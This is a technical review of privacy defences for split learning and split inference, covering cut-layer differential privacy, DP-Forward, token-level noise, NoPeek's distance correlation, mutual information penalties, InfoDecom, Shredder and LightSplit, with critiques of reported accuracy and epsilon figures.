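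They then added Laplace noise to the representation at settings from ε = 10 to ε = 1. At ε = 1, accuracy fell to 50 per cent. They report accuracy at the milder settings only as a curve. The noise reduced the distance correlation of the most revealing channels by up to 63 per cent. They judged leakage by similarity measures like this one and by eye, without training a decoder.

For five classes of these sizes, accuracy at ε = 1 can be at most about 44 per cent. If Abuadbba and colleagues also added noise to the test heartbeats, an accuracy of 50 per cent means that ε = 1 cannot have applied to the whole representation. They state neither a clipping bound nor a sensitivity, and without these the ε describes an amount of noise but provides no privacy guarantee.

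The same check raises doubts about a test with several clients. Pham, Phan and Chilamkurti (2024), in *Enhancing Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Differentially Private Split Learning*, divided the MNIST digits among five clients, who took turns training a small network with one server. Some of the clients added Gaussian noise at ε = 2 (accuracies in per cent):

| Clients adding noise | Accuracy for those clients | Accuracy for the others |
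|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.2 |
| One | 66.3 | 98.8 |
| Two | 70.1 and 69.3 | 98.3 |
| All five | 73.4 on average | – |

If ε = 2 protects each representation as a whole, accuracy on ten classes cannot exceed 45 per cent, so reaching 73 per cent on noisy representations is impossible.

The comparison between rows is informative whatever the true ε was. A client that adds noise, such as one with especially sensitive records, does worse when the others do not, because the server's layers lose some of their ability to handle noisy data while they train on clean data. To counter this, Pham and colleagues have the server add extra noise to copies of the cleaner representations and train on these too.

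Pham and colleagues also compared places to add the noise. A client can add it to the raw image or after any of its layers, and because differential privacy survives post-processing, the guarantee extends to whatever the later layers compute. At the same setting, noise in the raw image reduced leakage the most but damaged accuracy badly. Noise at the cut layer gave the best balance between leakage and accuracy. They therefore recommend adding it there and making the representation smaller, which also reduces traffic.

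For split inference, Ryu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Can differential privacy practically protect collaborative deep learning inference for IoT?*, tested three networks, each divided between small devices and a cloud server. They looked for a privacy budget that would stop a reconstruction attack at the least cost in accuracy. The losses at that budget varied greatly between image collections:

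| Images | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.476% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 2.066% |
| STL-10 (everyday objects) | 5.021% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 12.454% |

Ryu and colleagues conclude that the method is practical when the images within a class look alike. Traffic signs of the same type look much alike, for example, while photographs of dogs may have little in common.

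If the house-number classifier was still right 90 per cent of the time, its ε was at least 4.4 for each image, which is too high for a strong guarantee. The loss of only half a per cent in accuracy is therefore not evidence that strong local differential privacy preserves accuracy. More plausibly, a reconstruction attack fails long before the formal guarantee becomes strong, because the attacker has to recover thousands of pixel values through the noise, while the server has to recover only one of ten classes.

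### Noise on whole sentences: DP-Forward

Du and colleagues applied local differential privacy to BERT, a language model with 110 million weights and 12 encoder layers. They fine-tuned it on three binary classification tasks: the sentiment of short (SST-2) and long (IMDb) film reviews, and whether two Quora questions mean the same thing (QQP). The client scales the representation of a whole text to length C, adds Gaussian noise and sends the result, both during training and when using the finished model.

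The usual noise formula has a proof only for ε up to 1, and even there it adds more noise than necessary. Du and colleagues instead calculate the smallest noise that satisfies the definition exactly. They fixed δ at 10⁻⁵ and left the labels unprotected in this test. The table gives their accuracies with noise after BERT's last layer, in per cent. The final column gives Φ(C/σ), the most any classifier could score on two equally common classes with the smallest Gaussian noise for sensitivity 2C:

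| Local ε | SST-2 | IMDb | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55.2 | 53.5 | 52.8 |
| 1 | 60.2 | 56.8 | 55.3 |
| 2 | 66.9 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| 4 | 77.4 | 70.9 | 67.8 |
| 8 | 87.4 | 81.1 | 79.7 |

Both collections have almost equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, yet every result is above the limit. The most likely explanation is that the experiments used a sensitivity of C, although the paper's theory requires 2C. That would raise the limits to 55.7, 60.6, 69.2, 82.3 and 95.2 per cent, above all the results. Du and colleagues also report a noise variance of about 0.6 at ε = 8, where a sensitivity of 2 would require 1.44. If the noise was half as large as it should have been, the run labelled ε = 8 had a true ε of about 19.

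In a second set of tests, Du and colleagues compared their method with DP-SGD. DP-SGD protects the trained model, not the messages, so they had to put both on the same scale. They randomised the labels as well, and assumed that a trusted shuffler mixes the messages of all users before the server sees them. Hiding who sent what turns a weak local guarantee into a much stronger one for the dataset as a whole. These are the accuracies at a dataset-level ε of about 3, in per cent:

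| Where the noise goes | SST-2 | IMDb | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | 61.5 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| After encoder 1 | 81.0 | 50.2 | 78.9 |
| After encoder 5 | 86.6 | 77.1 | 87.7 |
| After encoder 11 | 89.7 | 81.9 | 90.0 |
| Final output | 90.1 | 81.6 | 89.9 |
| Gradients (DP-SGD) | 87.1 | 78.3 | 83.5 |
| No noise | 91.8 | 83.8 | 90.2 |

If the sensitivity was also too small here, the comparison makes DP-Forward look better than it is. The trend from top to bottom does not depend on that, and it agrees with Pham and colleagues' finding for images that noise does less harm at a deeper layer. But at the final output, the client has run all of BERT and left the server only a small classifier, which removes most of the reason for splitting the network.

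Du and colleagues also attacked the representations directly. The noise lowered the success of text recovery by up to 88 percentage points and of sensitive-attribute inference by about 41. As expected, DP-SGD did not protect against text recovery. The attacks tested the noise actually used, so an error in ε would not affect these results.

### Noise on single tokens

Adding noise to the input embeddings reduces accuracy to nearly chance, as the top row of the table shows. Because phones can run only the embedding layer, methods designed for them have to add noise there, and therefore protect each token separately instead of the text as a whole.

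In *Split-and-Denoise* (Mai, Yan and colleagues, 2023), the client looks up the vector for each token, adds noise and sends the result. The guarantee is metric differential privacy, although the title mentions local differential privacy. This guarantee weakens as the distance between two tokens' vectors grows, because the factor e^ε becomes e^(η‖x − x′‖), where x and x′ are the vectors and η is the privacy parameter. For vectors a distance of 1 apart, η = 100 allows the same change in the odds as ε = 100, which is no protection in the formal sense.

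The noise has a random direction and an average length of d/η, where d is the number of coordinates. For BERT-base, where d = 768, the average length at η = 100 is 7.7. Mai and colleagues tested an attack that replaces each noisy vector with the nearest token in the vocabulary. It identified fewer than 1 per cent of tokens for BERT models at η up to 500. The evidence for privacy here is that this attack failed, but a server that also used the surrounding words might identify more tokens.

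The server runs the rest of the model on the noisy vectors and returns an output vector, which the client cleans up with a second, smaller model. The server trains this denoiser in advance on public text. The client can denoise better than the server because it knows its own input and exactly what noise it added.

Across the models tested, the average loss of accuracy was between 4 and 5.3 per cent, but accuracy is a poor measure of performance on these tasks. Most sentence pairs in MRPC, a test of recognising paraphrases, are paraphrases, so a model can score well by nearly always answering yes. The small version of GPT-2 scored 68.8 per cent on MRPC at η = 1, against 72.0 without noise, but its AUC was only 0.542, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. BERT did better at comparing Quora questions, with an AUC of 0.675 at η = 100, while three earlier methods scored between 0.51 and 0.54. Mai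 and colleagues report that accuracy still needs improvement on larger models such as OPT-6.7B.

Their method returns one vector per text, so it suits classification but not text generation. It also sends a lot of data, since the vectors for 1,024 tokens of Llama3-8B take up more than 16 megabytes. Gu, Jin and colleagues (2026) address both problems in *Differentially Private and Communication Efficient Large Language Model Split Inference*. Their client first compresses each token's vector to fewer coordinates, each between −c and c. It then rounds every coordinate at random to one of 2ⁿ levels between −A and A, where A is larger than c. This random rounding provides the privacy, so the client adds no separate noise.

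With n = 1, the client sends one bit per coordinate. For a coordinate v, it sends +A with probability (A + v)/(2A) and −A otherwise, so the expected value is v. If A = 20c, the largest possible value, c, produces +A 52.5 per cent of the time, and the smallest, −c, produces it 47.5 per cent of the time. Each bit therefore reveals very little, but the server receives one for every coordinate.

Gu and colleagues express the total as μ, which compares the server's task to telling apart two bell curves of standard deviation 1 whose centres are μ apart. For d coordinates,

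μ = 2c · √((2ⁿ − 1)d) / √(A² − c²)

With 100 coordinates, n = 1 and A = 20c, μ is about 1, so the server could correctly distinguish two tokens at most about 69 per cent of the time. The formula is approximate, but becomes more accurate as the number of coordinates grows. With these settings, 1,024 tokens would need only 12.8 kilobytes.

The guarantee again covers one token. For a text of 100 tokens, μ grows by a factor of √100, so a per-token μ of 1 becomes 10 for the whole text. The server could then distinguish two completely different texts almost without error.

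### Why the server may remove noise

Gu and colleagues have the server correct errors. It trains a soft prompt, a short series of vectors that it places before the noisy input to help the unchanged language model handle the noise. They report a better balance of privacy and usefulness than earlier methods for both text generation and classification.

This does not weaken the guarantee, because it is post-processing: the server works only on the message and never uses the raw input.

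Xu, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Split Learning on Noisy Signals*, use two simpler techniques during training, scaling the noisy representation and randomly masking parts of it. Scaling helps because noise makes a vector much too long. If z is the clean representation, the server gets the smallest average squared error by multiplying the message by

‖z‖² / (‖z‖² + dσ²)

With the noise from the first example, the message has a squared error of about 1,240², or 1.5 million. Multiplying the message by the best factor, about 0.00000065, reduces the squared error to almost exactly 1, which is about what an estimate of zero for every coordinate would give. The scaling keeps the noise from overwhelming the server's later layers, but it recovers almost nothing about the input.

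Xu and colleagues report almost the same accuracy as without noise, even at high noise levels. The accuracy ceiling holds for every possible denoiser, so this result is possible only if ε is large for each message or if they measured accuracy on clean inputs. They also found that the denoised network resisted a reconstruction attack better than a network with noise alone. But an attacking server can always use the message as it arrived, so a client should not count on denoising for extra protection.

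Mai and colleagues prove a related limit. If a server's denoiser is unbiased, its error cannot fall below a bound that rises as the privacy guarantee gets stronger. The bound does not apply to scaling, which is biased towards zero. Denoising on the server still conflicts with privacy, because a server that could restore the clean representation could also decode it.

### Sending the same example many times

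In split learning, the client sends a new representation of each training example in every epoch (one pass through the training data). If it draws fresh noise each time, the server can reduce the noise by averaging the messages for the same example. Once the encoder has nearly stopped changing, averaging over 100 epochs cuts the noise to a tenth. In the first example, the length of the noise would fall from 1,240 to 124.

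By simple composition, 100 messages at ε = 0.5 add up to ε = 50. For Gaussian noise, the total can be calculated exactly, because 100 messages reveal as much as one message with a tenth of the noise. The total ε is then about 4.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵. To keep it at 0.5, the client would have to raise the noise from 19.4 to 194 per coordinate.

Carlini and colleagues attacked InstaHide, an encoding without differential privacy, and showed how much repeated encodings of the same image can reveal. InstaHide blends each private image with several others and flips the signs of random pixels. Its designers had published a challenge of 5,000 encodings made from 100 private images. The attackers trained a network to recognise which encodings shared a source image, grouped them, and combined each group into a nearly perfect copy of the original.

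Published tests differ in whether they count the privacy loss that accumulates when the same data is used repeatedly. Du and colleagues trained for three epochs and calculated the combined loss. Abuadbba and colleagues describe no such calculation. They trained their noise-free networks for 400 epochs, and with noise at ε = 1 per message, that many epochs would give a total of ε = 400 by simple composition. The methods of Mai and colleagues and of Gu and colleagues apply only to inference, where a client normally sends each text once.

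A client can avoid the problem by freezing the encoder. Each example then has the same representation throughout training, so the client can add noise once and the server can reuse the noisy representation in every epoch. Du and colleagues note that this reuse causes no additional privacy loss, though accuracy may fall because the client's layers no longer learn.

If the client trains the encoder, it does so on raw inputs, and the new weights can reveal something about them. Adding noise to the representations does not protect those weights. Du and colleagues suggest having a trusted party make the updates or combining them through secure aggregation, which they consider resource-intensive. They still updated the encoder in their own experiments to improve accuracy.

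## Training representations to depend less on the raw data

Dependence-reduction defences train the encoder to leave out whatever the task does not need, whereas noise at the cut layer obscures the whole representation. An encoder for traffic signs, for example, has to convey the type of sign but not the street behind it. The client therefore needs a measure of how strongly the representation depends on the input, and training must be able to lower that measure through small changes to the weights. NoPeek, a common baseline in later research, uses distance correlation.

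### Distance correlation

Ordinary correlation detects only straight-line relationships. If three examples have x = −1, 0 and 1, and z = x², then x determines z completely, but their correlation is 0 because z falls as much between x = −1 and 0 as it rises between 0 and 1. *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov, 2007) introduced a measure that detects every kind of dependence. It also works when x and z are vectors of different lengths, such as photographs and their representations.

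The measure compares how far apart two examples are in x with how far apart the same two are in z. For n examples:

1. Calculate the distance a between every two inputs and the distance b between their representations. This gives two n × n tables.
2. From each distance, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add the mean of the whole table. Call the results A and B.
3. Multiply each A by the B in the same position, add up the products and divide by n². This is the squared distance covariance, dCov².
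4. Do the same with A² and with B² to get the squared distance variances, dVar²(x) and dVar²(z).
5. The distance correlation is the square root of dCov² / √(dVar²(x) · dVar²(z)).

In the example, z is 1, 0 and 1. The row means are 1, 2/3 and 1 for x, with an overall mean of 8/9. For z they are 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3, with an overall mean of 4/9. The distance of example 1 from itself is 0, so its A is 0 − 1 − 1 + 8/9 = −10/9. The other values follow in the same way:

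| Examples compared | Positions in the table | a | b | A | B | A × B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 with 1, 3 with 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −10/9 | −2/9 | 20/81 |
| 2 with 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −4/9 | −8/9 | 32/81 |
| 1 with 2, 2 with 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 8/81 |
| 1 with 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8/9 | −2/9 | −16/81 |

The nine products add up to 72/81, so dCov² is 8/81. The variances are dVar²(x) = 40/81 and dVar²(z) = 16/81. The distance correlation is therefore the square root of 8/√640, or about 0.56.

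The population distance correlation between two variables is 0 only if they are independent. It is 1 when one is a shifted, rescaled, rotated or reflected copy of the other. Shuffling coordinates is one such change, so pixels sent in a secret order would still have a distance correlation of 1 with the originals. The secret orderings that Gupta and Raskar counted in their case for split learning would therefore not lower it.

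During training, the client can only estimate the score from a batch of examples, and the estimate tends to be too high. *An Updated Literature Review of Distance Correlation and its Applications* (Edelmann, Fokianos and Pitsillou, 2017) cites a proof that, for a fixed number of examples, the estimate approaches 1 as the vectors have more coordinates, even if the vectors are independent. The proof assumes that the coordinates within each vector are also independent, which pixels are not. Still, scores from different batch sizes or layers are not directly comparable.

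### How NoPeek trains the encoder

Vepakomma, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *NoPeek*, add the distance correlation to the ordinary training loss:

α₁ · DCOR(X, Z) + α₂ · CCE(Y_true, Y)

X is a batch of raw inputs, Z their representations, Y_true the correct labels and Y the network's predictions. CCE is categorical cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The weights α₁ and α₂ set the balance between hiding the input and classifying it correctly.

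The new term is easy to add to split learning because the client has both X and Z, so it can calculate DCOR and its gradient with respect to Z without the server. The server calculates the cross-entropy and returns the gradient at the cut layer as before. The client adds the two gradients in the chosen proportions and backpropagates the result through the encoder. The parties exchange no extra data, and after training the client only runs the encoder.

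The first messages would reveal the most, because the new term has not yet had time to change the encoder. Vepakomma and colleagues therefore begin with a burn-in period, in which the client works alone before sending anything. It searches for representations that maximise their distance correlation with the labels minus their distance correlation with the raw data. At each iteration it multiplies the current representations by a matrix calculated from the inputs and labels. The resulting representations serve as a starting point for the encoder. Vepakomma and colleagues found this step crucial for preventing reconstruction in the early epochs.

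The distance correlation code in the paper follows the steps above and is the better choice for implementing the method. The gradient formula in the appendix uses squared distances, so it detects only linear dependence and would give 0 for x and x².

### Tests of NoPeek

An earlier version penalised the logarithm of the distance correlation. In *Reducing leakage in distributed deep learning for sensitive health data*, Vepakomma, Gupta and colleagues (2019) report that this penalty lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.19 on MNIST digits and from 0.92 to 0.33 on microscope images of colorectal tissue. Accuracy on the tissue images was about 0.69 with or without the defence, but training took more epochs when α₁ was larger.

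The 2019 paper also proves that lowering distance covariance lowers the Kullback–Leibler divergence between X and Z, which it uses to measure how easily an attacker can invert the representation. This divergence measures how differently two variables are distributed. It is 0 when Z is an exact copy of X, so a low value does not show that the representation protects X, and evidence for the method has to come from testing it against attacks.

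In their 2020 paper, Vepakomma and colleagues test NoPeek against an attacker who has obtained some of the client's raw images together with their representations, as might happen after a data breach, and trains a decoder on these pairs. They trained one ResNet-18 with NoPeek and one without, then ran held-out images through each. For each network, they trained a decoder on 90 per cent of the resulting pairs and tested it on the rest. For CIFAR-10 this gave the attacker a generous 9,000 training pairs. They acknowledge that a better decoder design might exist.

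On CIFAR-10, with the network split near the middle, the decoder produced nothing meaningful from the NoPeek representations. Its reconstructions from the ordinary network were also imperfect. The paper shows sample images instead of error figures because the photographs are small.

The most informative test used UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, and a network that predicts age, race and gender. With NoPeek, the decoder's output moved closer to an average face, and most people were unidentifiable. The network's accuracy was about 0.82. As a baseline, Vepakomma and colleagues added uniform random noise to the same layer of an ordinary network. This also prevented reconstruction, but the classifier's accuracy fell to chance.

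The baseline shows that untargeted noise of that strength destroys the classifier. It does not show how well the classifier would have performed with weaker noise, or with noise that the server's layers had been trained to handle. The paper also measures the pixel error of the reconstructed faces, but warns that this is a poor guide to what a viewer would recognise.

The retinal images were from a task of grading diabetic eye disease. Such images can also reveal a patient's sex or whether they smoke, so Vepakomma and colleagues checked whether fine detail survived. They reduced the images to 64 × 64 pixels and split a ResNet-18 in the middle. The decoder's reconstructions were missing blood vessels and dark spots even without a defence, and were missing more of them with NoPeek. The evidence is again sample pictures.

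Vepakomma and colleagues report that distance correlation fell from 0.6 to 0.22, with a much smaller relative loss of accuracy. Training without NoPeek also lowered distance correlation somewhat, since a classifier tends to discard details irrelevant to its task. A fully connected layer, which combines all its inputs, can reach a low distance correlation more easily than a convolutional layer, which preserves the layout of the image.

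A client can also use the method to hide a single attribute, by replacing X in the first term with that attribute. Vepakomma and colleagues did this for race in UTKFace while training the network to predict age and gender. The decoder then reconstructed the faces poorly. But they did not train a classifier to infer race from the representations, which would have tested directly whether the method hid it.

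### What NoPeek leaves out

Vepakomma and colleagues limit their claims to reconstruction of raw data from representations. They exclude membership inference, malicious training, model extraction (copying the model), model inversion and adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause errors). Malicious training includes feature-space hijacking, in which the server sends false gradients that work against the NoPeek term in training the encoder.

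They describe differential privacy as mainly a protection against membership inference that usually reduces accuracy more but is meant to provide a worst-case guarantee. This description fits DP-SGD but is too narrow for local differential privacy, because clipping and noise at the cut layer also limit what anyone can reconstruct.

### Penalising mutual information

Several other defences penalise mutual information, I(X; Z), instead of distance correlation. Both measures are 0 only when the variables are independent, but mutual information also stays the same under any reversible change to Z. Calculating it exactly requires the probability of every possible image and representation, so these defences minimise an estimate or an upper bound.

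*MID* is short for mutual information regularisation-based defence. *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization* (2020) introduced it to limit the information in a model's final output. For neural networks, MID makes one layer random. The layer calculates a mean μ and a variance σ² for each coordinate, and the network draws the actual value from a bell curve with that mean and variance. *Rank Matters* (2024) gives the penalty for each coordinate as

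½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

If μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input, the penalty is 0 and the coordinate is pure noise. If μ = 3 and σ = 0.1 for some input, the penalty is 6.3 nats, or about 9 bits. Summed over the coordinates and averaged over all inputs, the penalty is an upper limit on the mutual information. Making a coordinate more precise increases the penalty, so training encourages precision only where it helps the task. *VFLAIR-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for split language models, includes a version of this method for the cut layer, with the random layer added to the client's part of the model.

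A helper network can also estimate the mutual information during training. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) does this and adds the estimate to the loss. The estimate is a lower bound on the true value, so a poor helper network can make the leakage look smaller than it is, especially when the encoder is trained to lower the estimate.

An estimator called CLUB gives an upper limit on how much information representations carry about their inputs, but only if its helper network is accurate enough. This network learns how probable each representation is for a given input. CLUB's estimate is the average log probability for true pairs of input and representation minus the average for mismatched pairs. *Robust and IP-Protecting Vertical Federated Learning against Unexpected Quitting of Parties* (2023) uses CLUB to protect labels instead of inputs. The company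 that has the labels trains the system so that the other company's representations carry less information about those labels.

### InfoDecom

Deng, Lu and Duan (2025), in *InfoDecom*, address a problem with phones and other weak devices. These can run only a few layers, so their representations still contain most of the image. Hiding that much information takes a lot of noise. InfoDecom removes some of it first, in two steps, and then adds the noise:

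1. The client divides each image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and converts each block into 64 frequency coefficients, as JPEG compression does. It deletes the low frequencies, which carry the broad shapes and shades that people see most easily. In the standard setting it keeps 54 coefficients.
2. During training, the loss includes the average squared distance between the representations of randomly paired inputs, multiplied by a weight λ. This pulls representations together so that they are harder to tell apart. Deng and colleagues took the idea from CLUB, but the term is not itself an estimate of mutual information.
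3. The client adds Gaussian noise, with a scale calculated from how strongly the representation responds to changes in the input. This step comes with a lower limit on an attacker's reconstruction error.

Deng and colleagues attacked the system with a trained decoder like that of He and colleagues. These are their CIFAR-10 results for the complete method and for versions that leave out one step, with the error on a scale from −1 to 1:

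| Version | Accuracy | Reconstruction error (MSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 73.3% | 0.0843 |
| All frequencies kept | 62.7% | 0.0849 |
| No penalty on distances | 74.5% | 0.0835 |
| No noise | 72.7% | 0.0826 |

Deleting the low frequencies clearly helped accuracy, because the remaining information needed less noise. The other two steps made little difference to this attack. Raising λ from 1 to 60 lowered accuracy from 75.7 to 59.6 per cent but raised the error only from 0.0822 to 0.0887.

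The attacker's error is modest at the standard setting. When Deng and colleagues kept only 18 coefficients, the classifier did no better than chance and the error rose to 0.249, about what an attacker would get by always guessing the average colour. The standard setting gives a third of that error, equivalent to about 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is almost the same as the error of Zhu and colleagues' passive attack on an undefended network cut at a much deeper layer. Deng and colleagues still found a better balance between accuracy and error than with NoPeek.

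The method is also slower. Processing one face image on the client took 6.64 milliseconds, compared with 0.26 for the encoder alone, although a few milliseconds would rarely matter to a user.

### Training against a simulated attacker

Adversarial representation learning uses an attack itself as the measure of leakage. The client trains a simulated attacker alongside the encoder and alternates between two updates:

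1. With the encoder fixed, the attacker learns to recover the input, or a private attribute, from the representations.
2. With the attacker fixed, the encoder learns to do well on the task while making the attacker do badly.

ML-ARL, which Deng and colleagues describe in their survey of earlier work, trains the encoder to make the attacker as uncertain as possible about a private attribute, so that the attacker gives every answer the same probability. Making the attacker wrong as often as possible would be a mistake, because if it were wrong about a yes-or-no attribute 95 per cent of the time, anyone could reverse its answers and be right just as often.

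Training an encoder against a simulated attacker directly targets what the client wants to prevent, but the encoder learns to defeat one particular attacker. A real attacker can train a new network on the finished encoder's outputs, perhaps a larger one and for longer. If the simulated attacker fails, it is also hard to tell whether the encoder protects the data or the attacker was trained badly.

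The client calculates distance correlation with a fixed formula, so it needs no second network, which Vepakomma and colleagues present as an advantage. Distance correlation also needs no tuning, unlike the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which uses an adjustable function called a kernel to measure how similar two examples are. According to Edelmann and colleagues, distance covariance is HSIC with one particular choice of kernels.

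### Learned noise

Shredder, a defence for split inference, keeps the trained network as it is and learns what noise to add to the representation. Deng and colleagues give its loss as

cross-entropy − α · |δ|

where δ is the noise and |δ| its size. Training rewards large noise and penalises noise that causes wrong predictions. The noise therefore grows mostly in directions that the server's layers ignore. Shredder's designers use the ratio of signal to noise as a stand-in for mutual information, on the reasoning that a weaker signal conveys less.

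Shredder can keep accuracy high because its noise preserves the differences between inputs that the task needs. Local differential privacy requires noise that hides every difference between two inputs, so Shredder's noise has no ε. The size of the noise, |δ|, can also be a misleading measure of protection. If the client added the same large vector to every representation, |δ| would be high, but a decoder trained on the altered representations would learn to subtract it. The protection depends on how much the noise varies from one message to the next, and on whether that variation covers the details an attacker wants.

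### Discarding dimensions: LightSplit

Unlike the defences so far, LightSplit, by Cihangiroglu and colleagues, shrinks the representation z before it leaves the client. It uses a random matrix R with 4,096 rows and 512 columns, whose columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The client sends Rᵀz, which has 512 numbers instead of 4,096. The server restores the size its layers expect by multiplying the message by R or running it through a small trained network, but neither can recover what the projection removed. R stays the same throughout training and is not secret, since the server uses it too.

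A random projection approximately preserves the relative distances between examples, so classes that were far apart stay apart. The projection alone would therefore hardly change the distance correlation with the input, which depends on those same distances. A smaller message also doesn't guarantee that the image is unrecoverable. At the usual 32 bits each, 512 numbers take up 2,048 bytes, compared with 3,072 for the uncompressed photograph. Cihangiroglu and colleagues cite a proof that someone with a good generative model of the data can recover a signal from far fewer measurements than it has dimensions.

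The defence therefore has a second component, within-class compaction. For each class in a batch, the client calculates the average message and penalises each message's squared distance from it, with a weight λ. This is meant to keep information about the input's class, which the server needs, and remove information that distinguishes the input from others of the same class, which the server does not need. If compaction worked perfectly, the server would learn only what a typical member of the class looks like.

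The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the task. With messages 8 to 32 times smaller, the classifiers lost between 0.5 and 1.8 per cent of their original accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, 2.2 to 5.8 per cent on traffic signs and 3.2 to 6 per cent on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they lost between 5 and 13.7 per cent. At 32 times compression on CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 59.5 per cent to between 51 and 53, so the network kept only 86 to 88 per cent of its original accuracy, whereas the paper's abstract reports more than 95 per cent at up to 32 times compression.

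Cihangiroglu and colleagues tested reconstruction with the passive attack of Zhu and colleagues, using CIFAR-10 and messages an eighth of the original size. For comparison, they also tried a compressor that the client trains along with the network:

| Defence | MSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0076 | 0.83 |
| Trained compressor | 0.0185 | 0.68 |
| LightSplit without compaction | 0.0163 | 0.52 |
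| LightSplit, λ = 0.01 | 0.0263 | 0.37 |
| LightSplit, λ = 0.1 | 0.0191 | 0.53 |

LightSplit clearly made the attack less accurate, but did not stop it. Without compaction, the shapes of objects were still visible. All the SSIM scores are above 0.3, which He and colleagues treated as the limit of recognition, although Cihangiroglu and colleagues describe the images at λ = 0.1 as unidentifiable. Stronger compaction did not consistently help, since both measures were worse for the attacker at λ = 0.01 than at λ = 0.1. The trained compressor protected better than the random projection on only one of the two measures.

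A second attack, UnSplit, adjusts a copy of the encoder and a guess at the image until they produce the message that the client sent. Against LightSplit, it returned black images, with exactly the same error at every compression ratio, at every λ and for five more random projections. The attack was probably not working at all, so its failure is weak evidence about how much information the messages contained.

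Compaction can also greatly reduce accuracy. When the clients shared one encoder and the network was cut at the deeper of two points, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by roughly 5 to 8 per cent whatever the value of λ. With the shallower cut, the drop in accuracy grew with λ and reached nearly 20 per cent at the strongest setting. When each client had its own encoder, with the deeper cut and the fixed matrix on the server, the drop rose from 9 per cent without compaction to 33 per cent at λ = 0.01 and nearly 50 per cent at λ = 0.1.

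Cihangiroglu and colleagues state that LightSplit provides no formal privacy guarantee and suggest combining it with differential privacy where one is needed. They also exclude malicious servers and attacks on labels.

### Averages and successful training

In *The Art of Mixology*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) call the protection from methods like NoPeek "typically heuristic rather than formally guaranteed".

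The training losses are averages over the training data, whereas the limit in differential privacy applies to every input. An encoder can reach a low average while leaving a few rare inputs almost intact. A hospital's network might hide ordinary scans well but still reveal the one with an unusual implant, which is also the easiest to link to a patient. The average also covers only the kinds of input in the training set, so if a phone later sends a different kind of photograph, the average does not measure how much its representation reveals.

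The protection also depends on how well the training worked, whereas clipping and noise give the same guarantee for any encoder, even one with random weights. A NoPeek encoder protects its inputs only once training has lowered the distance correlation, and training has to balance this against the task. MID, adversarial learning and Shredder depend on training in the same way. LightSplit's projection removes the same dimensions from the first message onwards, but the encoder trains with the projection in place and learns to put useful information in the remaining dimensions. Training therefore affects how much of the image those dimensions carry. InfoDecom is a partial exception, because the client calculates the noise from the finished encoder's response to its inputs.

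## What a low dependence score does and does not prove

Distance correlation and mutual information measure how strongly messages depend on inputs on average, while ε limits what any single message can reveal about any single input. A low score on either measure therefore does not limit ε, although a finite ε does limit mutual information.

### From ε to mutual information

Let p(z | x) be the probability that a client with input x sends the message z, and let p(z) be the probability of z over all inputs. The mutual information I(X; Z) is the average of ln [p(z | x) / p(z)] over the inputs and messages that occur. Its unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. If the client satisfies local differential privacy with δ = 0, a limit follows in three steps:

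1. By definition, p(z | x) ≤ e^ε · p(z | x′) for every other input x′.
2. The overall probability p(z) is a weighted average of the values p(z | x′). Averaging the right-hand side over x′ therefore gives p(z | x) ≤ e^ε · p(z).
3. The logarithm of p(z | x) / p(z) is then at most ε for every input and message, so its average, I(X; Z), is at most ε nats.

Step 2 works with any weights, so the limit holds for every data distribution. Cuff and Yu (2016), in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*, prove a tighter limit that simplifies to ε · tanh(ε/2) nats. Their limit is 0.005 nats at ε = 0.1, 0.46 at ε = 1 and almost 8 at ε = 8.

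At ε = 8, an attacker may become almost certain which of two known photographs the client sent. But 8 nats are only 11.5 bits, and an uncompressed CIFAR-10 photograph takes up 24,576 bits. The attacker might use the message to identify one photograph among 3,000 they already have, but it cannot carry the details of an unknown one. This helps explain why noise that is too weak for a strong formal guarantee can still prevent reconstruction.

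With a positive δ, the limit also depends on how many inputs are possible. Cuff and Yu describe a client that sends the whole input with probability δ and otherwise sends a fixed symbol. If the input is one of N equally likely values, the mutual information is δ · log N. For δ = 10⁻⁵ and all possible CIFAR-10 images, that is about 0.25 bits, even though one client in 100,000 sends its full image. Gaussian noise does not fail in this way. For a representation clipped to length C, the mutual information is at most 2C²/σ² nats, or 0.005 nats with the σ = 19.4 calculated earlier for ε = 0.5.

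For a dataset, as in DP-SGD, the limit covers what an observer who already knows all the other records can learn about one record. An observer who knows less may learn more. Suppose 1,000 people all have the same secret bit, and a curator publishes the average with enough Laplace noise for ε = 1. The noise has a scale of only 0.001, so the average reveals everyone's bit. The guarantee still holds because an observer who knew 999 of the bits would already know the last one.

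### Why the converse fails

Like the unprotected messages in split learning, an encoder without noise has no finite ε if it gives any two inputs different representations, however low its distance correlation is.

The mutual information between an image and its representation can also be high when their distance correlation is low. For an encoder without noise, the mutual information equals the entropy of the representation, the average amount of information it contains. If every image has a different representation, the representation contains all the information in the image.

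Székely and Rizzo (2009), in *Rejoinder*, give an example with two sine waves, x = sin U and z = sin 3U, where U is a random angle. By a standard identity, z = 3x − 4x³, so x determines z exactly, and anyone who sees z can narrow x down to at most three values. Yet in their simulations, the distance correlation between sines of different whole multiples of U was always below 1/3. Replacing the 3 with larger and larger odd numbers makes z rise and fall more often as x changes, and the distance correlation approaches 0 even though x still determines z exactly.

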